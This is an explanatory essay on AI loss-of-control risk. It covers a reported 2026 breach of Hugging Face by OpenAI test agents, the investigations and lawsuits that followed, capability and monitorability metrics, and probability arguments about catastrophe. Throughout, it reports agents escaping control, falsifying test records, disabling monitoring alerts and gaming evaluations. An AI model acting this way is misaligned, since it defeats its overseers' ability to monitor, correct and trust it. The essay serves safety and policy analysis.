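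Nobody can measure how far an incident goes toward a takeover, so Cotra's "halfway" deserves the same caution as Hubinger's 10%. Findings from her co-author, Greenblatt (2026), also weaken the comparison. In a summary with the same title as their report, Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but the falsified entries that the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice.

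Cotra answers that agents could use the same methods to hide from people if they had a reason to. That is plausible, and it makes her forecast hard to check. Its deadline is around the end of February 2027, but if agents did establish a well-hidden foothold by then, outsiders might not see it.

### Which facts tell between them

If negligence is the whole explanation, careful organisations should have few such incidents, and OpenAI's should mostly stop once its monitors are running everywhere. If Cotra is right, agents will begin to defeat monitors that are running. Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Their position implies that known precautions should work for now, but less well later unless companies invest in better ones.

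Tech Policy Press describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in this kind of testing. A model was given an impossible task and tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers. This is very close to what happened at OpenAI, so negligence at that company can't explain why its agents tried to get out, though it may explain why they succeeded.

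OpenAI's technical report offers a more comforting explanation, calling the breach an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. But according to California's complaint against the company, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. The breach may still be an outlier in its size, but OpenAI evidently lost control of agents in tests repeatedly.

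The best evidence for Cotra came in October. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is one of the abilities that her scenario requires. Nguyen and colleagues could rightly reply that a company shouldn't give its agents access to its monitoring controls, but they would then be conceding that switching the monitors on is not enough.

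Other facts count against the alarming view. The Indian Express suggests that a stronger claim of loss of control should require evidence of agents that have their own aims, resist being stopped, or repeatedly defeat the controls on them. The July agents did get out again within about a day of the restart. But their goal was to pass the test they had been given, and there are no reports that they resisted the shutdown. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses Samuel Hammond's similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one that has left its servers and is evading human control.

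Some agents also refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. So the models' training had partly worked, but not well enough to stop other agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reading fits these facts best so far. The company had left out precautions that would probably have worked, though the agents' behaviour would have needed explaining even with those precautions in place. A similar breach at a company whose monitors were running and whose staff responded to alerts would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's view.

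### An investigation of the agents, not the company

OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much detail, as Platformer points out, and it let outsiders in voluntarily. The three investigators spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two, as OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation was worthwhile because it corrected the common belief that the agents were after the answers and revealed the attempts to falsify records. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and kept the right to remove any non-public information, although the investigators say that no important redactions went unmentioned. They also had too much material to analyze themselves, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

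A more serious limit was the investigation's agreed scope, which covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company had investigated. Those questions matter most to anyone who suspects negligence, and most of the public evidence about them comes from OpenAI. After a plane crash, by contrast, investigators don't need the airline's permission to look at its maintenance records. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such incidents could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

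### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the June test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

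OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Several safety experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that the models seemed to have reached the "critical" level of danger, at which OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to pause. So the company did something close to what it had promised, at considerable cost, but only after the breach.

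These improvements address the failures that Nguyen and colleagues describe. But they depend on alerts reaching people, which is why the October discovery matters, and on staff feeling free to raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues call it telling that OpenAI later fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out about safety. The three researchers dispute this.

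### Inquiries and a lawsuit

Governments had been watching the public release of models, but the attack happened during internal tests. OpenAI had delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, as Lawfare notes, but that did not prevent the model from taking part. The research model was never going to be released, so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

After the breach, several authorities used existing laws to investigate. A Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry, as did attorneys general in states including California, Alabama and Montana. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. It took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential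 consumer harms*. The FTC plans to demand information and seek testimony from executives, whereas METR had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation.

National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* explains that, under the old law, a developer might be acting unfairly if it failed to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, and deceptively if it exaggerated its safeguards. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

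California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That complaint is fair, but it is a weak defence against the charge that the breach was predictable.

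The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could matter much more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

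A court order could help a lot if negligence was the main problem, since a judge can require a company to use existing precautions. It would do less about the danger that worries Cotra, because nobody has invented the method of control needed to address it.

### Slow institutions and a cheap lesson

The European Commission has moved more slowly. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment despite the AI Act's exemption for research. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently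 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

By then, almost five months had passed since an attack that took about two and a half days. An inquiry that slow can't interrupt an attack, though it can still deter the next careless company, and investigators need time to be fair. To interrupt an attack, people have to depend on the developer and on the target's own defences. The developer had about six weeks of warning before the break-in and did not use it well. Hugging Face's defences worked, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to invest in resilience, though an organisation with less expertise in AI might not have noticed the attack.

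Institutions learned too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, but they may have learned early enough to prevent something worse, since OpenAI changed its rules and several governments began asking questions after an incident that did little lasting damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to get lessons like this from incidents that did little harm. They had not expected a leading company to see the early signs three times in six weeks and carry on with its tests.

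## Whether AI is growing stronger faster than the means of overseeing it

Wiener's condition for avoiding disaster was that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' abilities. Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter fear that it won't. It should be possible to check this by measuring how fast understanding and abilities are each growing.

### A gap without a unit

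Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the comparison as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) stands for the capabilities of AI systems at time t that could have serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, test, monitor, restrain and interrupt those systems. It is close to governance capacity but also includes unproven abilities. G(t) is the gap between the two, which widens whenever C_AI rises faster than C_control.

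A widening gap doesn't have to end in catastrophe. Suppose the water behind a dam is five metres below the top and rises by 20 centimetres a year, while builders raise the dam by 10. The margin shrinks every year, but the water won't reach the top for 50 years, and the builders may speed up in the meantime. A constant gap can also be disastrous. If water is already pouring over the top, raising the dam only as fast as the water rises won't stop the valley from flooding.

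So the size of the gap matters, as well as whether it is growing or shrinking. Sienicki and Sienicki call the size at which control stops being adequate G_crit, but they don't put a number on it. They point out that a gap above G_crit means only that control has failed. Whether that failure becomes an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI then does and whether people can recover.

Nobody has a unit that measures both what an AI can do and how well people can restrain it. Converting each to a score between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on what counts as a full score. Suppose the longest task an AI can finish grows from 2 hours to 16, while the share of its actions that a monitor checks grows from 50% to 70%. If 100 hours counts as a full score, the AI's score rises by 0.14 and the monitor's by 0.20, so oversight appears to be growing faster. If 16 hours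 counts as a full score, the AI's score rises by 0.875, so capability appears to be growing faster.

Even C_AI, taken alone, has no scale with equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts AI benchmarks with a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. No AI benchmark has this property, so a model that gains ten points may have improved a lot or hardly at all. This is equally a problem for claims that AI progress is accelerating and claims that it has stalled.

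One of Sienicki and Sienicki's comparisons does have a common unit. They define control lag as the situation in which important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. Unlike G, this lag can be measured, because the time between changes and the time people need to respond can both be counted in days. A lag doesn't prove that safeguards will fail, since the old ones may work on the new system, and a developer can always wait.

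### The length of tasks

The best-known measure of AI's abilities also uses time. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of the same tasks and times them. One task that Understanding AI describes, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes a human programmer about eight hours.

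For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. The people METR times are also new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would be quicker.

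These are some of the results:

| Model | Year | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar acceleration with its index, which combines many benchmarks. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

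The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason in writing before they answer. Companies train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't keep expanding so fast. That is plausible, but METR's data can't confirm it because its test has run out of tasks that are hard enough.

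METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Soon after introducing this larger set of tasks, METR (2026) reported that models had nearly saturated it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted in October that no frontier model since the spring had a usable figure.

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

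When a capability test stops working, overseers lose a measure of the model's strength and also some of their ability to control it, even if the safeguards haven't changed, because knowing what a model can do is part of controlling it.

### How much of the research AI does

Task lengths come from a test, but the early writers worried about how AI would contribute to its own development. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

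Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic got this number. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI collaborates under close direction. "Leads" refers to level 4, where AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic had its own models rate internal records of its work, including Slack messages. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

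Records are probably better evidence than employees' memories. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. But the new method asks Claude how much Claude contributed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

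The figure is also a poor guide to speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If Claude led none of the work but helped people do every task in half the time, research would be twice as fast. Telling these cases apart requires a direct estimate of the pace of research.

Between August and October, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Claude still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the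 most important parts of training.

The estimate surprised some well-informed people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Ryan Greenblatt, who worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already reached what its own safety framework calls "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because a company can double its pace while still needing people for the hardest parts of the work, which may then hold up the rest.

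Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so readers can see what a competent evaluator concluded but not most of the key evidence.

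### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't need harder and harder tasks. Altman and Brockman suggested using it for the industry limits they called for at the end of that month.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. OpenAI tracks the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the logarithm of a measure called perplexity, and both are lower when the model predicts the text better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives losses on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving major open problems in mathematics.

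Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, this means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%. That improvement in guessing looks modest compared with the large change in what the models could do. Pachocki expects further surprises at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 and doesn't know what they will be.

He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This avoids the need for a common unit, because developers only have to agree that a particular level of capability requires a particular level of control. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify what the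 milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and misses what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative") reports the comparison he made with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

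| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach an agent to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

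Comparing companies is difficult too. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki had already admitted most of these weaknesses, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". So he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how much a limit can rely on loss. The table shows that Kaplan is right, at least for a limit that uses loss alone. OpenAI's own history also supports him. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far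 more useful. Loss could still be a good warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one.

### Strong on tests, uneven at work

Scores on all these measures are rising, but a high score doesn't guarantee dependable work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, because they have clear instructions and a program can score the results. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and produce results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

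Performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Software can pass every automatic check and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

Even on the clean tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Finishing one two-hour task therefore doesn't mean that it will finish another.

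This unevenness is partly reassuring, because a secret plan to take over a company's computers has many steps and an unreliable agent will probably fail at one. Consistent with this, METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14½ hours at 50% reliability (later corrected to about 12) but only about an hour at 80%. Still, hundreds of agents can each try, and one success may be enough. Unreliability also weakens oversight when the overseer is an AI, as is increasingly the case.

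### What people can see

There are fewer measurements of control than of capability, and most measure effort. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. According to Mint, a slower system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further automated check and passed about 50 of them to people. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety, a figure Anthropic calls conservative.

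This is far more supervision than OpenAI gave the tests that went wrong in July. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed, so a block rate of one in 47,000 might mean either that the agents almost never misbehave or that the monitor almost never catches them.

Some results do measure behaviour, and they have improved. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, an outside company, found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in its scoring in only 0.8% of cases. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 exploited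 such flaws in about 51% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 63%, so the improvement hasn't reached the whole industry.

METR warned in June that such good news could mislead. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI was noticing and reporting it. METR wrote that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. About two weeks later, agents running Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during tests in which OpenAI wasn't monitoring their written reasoning. METR had overestimated OpenAI's monitoring, but its warning about later models still applies. Kaplan similarly points out that Anthropic's models have scored better on misalignment as they have grown, but have also become better at recognising tests.

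It is somewhat unfair to treat bad behaviour as proof that AI is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Researchers can avoid this problem with a test that doesn't rely on the model's good faith. They can tell a model to misbehave without being caught, and count how often the monitor catches it. If monitors keep catching misbehaviour as models get stronger, good scores for behaviour deserve more trust.

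The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to oversee it, but newer models can do more without writing anything down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability the way METR measures task length. Without chain of thought (CoT), as the written reasoning is called, GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. This horizon had doubled about once a year across frontier models since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted a horizon of about 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

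The Astra figure is rough, because the model answers nearly all of the test questions correctly, and it doesn't show that Astra hides anything. But a person can plan quite a lot in 30 minutes, and a monitor that reads only what a model writes would miss any such planning the model did without writing it down. Of the available measurements, this is the clearest case of growing capability directly weakening a means of control.

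The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Sienicki and Sienicki cite, describes a gap between what tests before release measure and what a system does in the world. Tests may be too narrow, their questions may have leaked into the training data, and people may use the system under conditions quite different from those of the tests. Sienicki and Sienicki say that these problems create uncertainty but don't prove that the system has a hidden dangerous ability.

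Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They judged the overall evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards a risk but has serious flaws. They did not rate any study as strong on how well its results would carry over to real use. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because nobody can responsibly let an AI escape as a test.

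Their review covers systems from before mid-2025 and is already dated. They found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which means knowing what they are and whether they are being tested. In June 2026, however, METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers may have been right about the older models, and they warned that such assessments could lag behind the newest systems.

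Newer models from the leading companies behave better in tests, but people are losing some of their ability to tell whether that behaviour will last outside them. The better behaviour probably matters more for today's products, but the ability to tell matters more for much stronger systems. Without it, a developer can't distinguish a safe model from one that is careful only during tests, and so has no good way to decide when to stop.

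### One law measured in doublings

Laws are part of control too, and they also lag. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models 1,929 days later, on 2 August 2026. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the length of task that AI can finish doubled almost ten times in that period (1,929 ÷ 196 ≈ 9.8), roughly a 900-fold increase.

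The measured horizons show even more doublings than the long-run rate predicts, because growth sped up along the way. GPT-3, the best-known language model when the Commission made its proposal, had a horizon of about nine seconds. By May 2026 METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is 6,400 times as long, or between 12 and 13 doublings.

Even counting only from 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force, it was 731 days until the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. At the rate since 2023, that is between five and six doublings, or nearly a 50-fold increase. Someone defending the EU could argue for this later starting date because the original proposal had no special rules for these models and legislators added them during the negotiations, so the slow process did adapt.

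The sum leaves out several things that make the delay less alarming:

- Governments have faster tools than new laws. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within days of its release and lifted the controls 18 days later, about a seventh of one doubling.
- A longer task horizon is not the same as more harm, since most organisations are slow to adopt what a model can already do.
- Nobody knows how danger changes with task length. Going from nine seconds to 18 was a doubling and threatened nobody.
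- A law doesn't need rewriting at every doubling. The Commission can use the same powers over a model that nobody had imagined in 2021.

The last of these is the best defence of slow legislation, but it works only if the law's definitions still cover the right models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing to train than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and many took far less. Developers now get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a threshold that seemed high enough to catch only the strongest models can miss some of them.

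Slowing AI down would also reduce the lag. At the fastest rate METR has measured, the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes equals about two-thirds of a doubling to one full doubling. That would give a company's safety team some useful time but make little difference to a legislature.

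## How much evidence is needed to call a threat unfounded

No measurement of AI's abilities can show that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't. People have to judge the danger on incomplete evidence, and someone who calls it unfounded may be making any of four judgements:

- It is impossible, so no AI could ever do it.
- It is improbable, so it could happen but very likely won't.
- It is unsupported, so nobody has good evidence for it.
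- It is not worth acting on, so the remedy would cost more than it saves.

A threat can be improbable, unsupported by evidence, or not worth guarding against, and one of these can be true without the others. A fire in a particular house this year is improbable, and the owner probably has no evidence that one is coming, but insurance is still worth buying. Rain on the way to the shop may be quite likely and still not worth carrying an umbrella for.

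### Arguing for one thing and concluding another

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Broad and Metz (2026) quote in *AI could possibly end humanity*, thinks "we are very far away" from AI that resists being shut down. If he had to worry about either an escaped AI or an escaped virus killing millions of people, he says he would worry about the virus. He may well be right about the timing and the priorities, but a threat can be distant and smaller than another without being unfounded, and governments can prepare for both threats.

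Security consultants make a different leap in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, an article for businesses. It describes the extinction debate as more a matter of belief than of hard evidence, which is a judgement about how strong the evidence is. One of the consultants then points out that an AI "cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon", because of physical controls. That is a good reason to think one route to disaster improbable, but it doesn't apply to routes that don't involve nuclear weapons.

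Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) separates the judgements better than most. It calls a conscious AI rebelling against humanity science fiction today and considers other threats more pressing, but it also says that nobody can honestly put the risk of extinction, or at least of enormous damage, at zero.

Some sceptics ask for evidence that nobody could provide before the harm occurs. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the argument of Good and Bostrom with the record of 2023 to 2025 and found no sustained recursive self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no "intractable lethal misalignment". It was reasonable to ask for signs of the first two, but nobody can observe the third until it has killed people, so its absence so far is little reassurance.

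People who fear AI make the opposite mistake when they conclude that we will lose control of it because nobody has shown that we can control it. They can also be too quick to dismiss good news. In El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections*, the heads of two AI safety groups attribute the absence of a major catastrophe to chance or to the narrow goals of the models involved. They don't mention that the models may have been too weak to cause one, or that some of the safeguards may have worked.

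### A chain of steps that must all happen

A better argument for calling extinction improbable is that several things would all have to go wrong. A research team writing in Scientific American concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it aimed to do so, gained control of physical systems such as nuclear weapons or chemical plants, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without people to maintain it.

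Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) has a similar list of five abilities that would have to get much better before AI could threaten humanity: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. As an illustration, if AI had an even chance of becoming good enough at each, and the five were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

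Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a useful correction to stories in which one clever machine leads straight to the end of the world. But the result depends on how many steps someone lists. Ten steps at 50% each give only 0.1%, so a sceptic could make any danger look negligible by describing it in more detail. Splitting a 50% step into two equally likely steps shouldn't change the total, so each should get about 71%.

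The assumption of independence matters even more. An AI that is good at long-term planning will probably also be good at hiding and evading oversight, because these use many of the same skills. If it has a 50% chance of acquiring the first ability and then a 90% chance of acquiring each of the others, the chance of all five is about 33%, compared with about 3% if each had an independent 50% chance.

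Dependence between the steps can also support the sceptics. If people noticed the first dangerous ability and responded, the later steps would become harder. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other four only 20%, the chance of all five happening falls to 0.08%. The estimate therefore depends on whether warnings make people act, and the record of 2026 on that is mixed.

There may also be more than one chain of steps that leads to disaster. Ten independent chains, each with a 3% chance of being completed, would give about a 26% chance that at least one is. Some of the steps are also unnecessary for an existential catastrophe in the wider sense. An AI that took permanent control of people's future could keep people alive to run the power stations, so it would not need to be able to survive without them.

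The *Scientific American* essay says that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident, and it does not conclude that the threat is unfounded. The version on Common Dreams (2025) nevertheless rejects shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits. That is a judgement about what is worth doing, and it accepts that the danger is real.

### Four barriers, any one of which is enough

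The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive instead of how it might die. They describe four possible barriers:

- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard, so nobody can build an extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would produce one.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy people.
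- Oversight: some powerful AI does have such goals, but people can reliably detect it and disable it.

If any one barrier holds, humanity survives. To find the chance of destruction, they multiply the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that a ban fails if the plateau has failed, and so on down the list. If each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 6.25%. They also work out the result for people with other views:

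| View | Plateau holds | Ban holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These inputs illustrate how the model works and are not measurements. None of the people in the table holds an absurd view of any single barrier, but small disagreements multiply across the barriers, so the results range from one in ten thousand to about two in three. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident, and that a fair reading of the difficulties gives a risk of at least 5%.

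Their estimates also cover a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. The figures should therefore be much higher than a forecast for the next decade, and they aren't directly comparable with Hinton's 10–20% within three decades.

The chain and the barriers use the same arithmetic. "Every step must happen" and "every barrier must fail" both mean multiplying a string of probabilities, which is why five steps at 50% and four barriers at 50% give similar answers. But framing the risk as barriers tends to shift the burden of explanation from the worried person, who would have to prove each step in the chain, to the sceptic, who has to say which barrier will hold and why. Cappelen and colleagues prefer their barrier version partly for this reason, since they think stories of survival may be just as speculative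 as stories of destruction.

They have a point, but someone who accepts the list of barriers has already accepted that destruction will happen unless something prevents it. A sceptic could reply that extremely powerful AI might have no reason to harm anyone, even without any special effort to make it that way. Cappelen and colleagues count this as alignment, which for them requires only indifference, not goodness. They doubt that indifference would last, because AI and people would compete for energy and other resources, and because companies would replace an indifferent AI with one that does useful work for them.

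### Barriers that fail together

The 6% figure assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that two futures are equally likely. In one, developers cooperate and each barrier has a 20% chance of failing. In the other, they race and each barrier has an 80% chance of failing. Averaged over both futures, each barrier still fails half the time, but the chance that all four fail is now about 21%, and almost all of that risk comes from the future where developers race.

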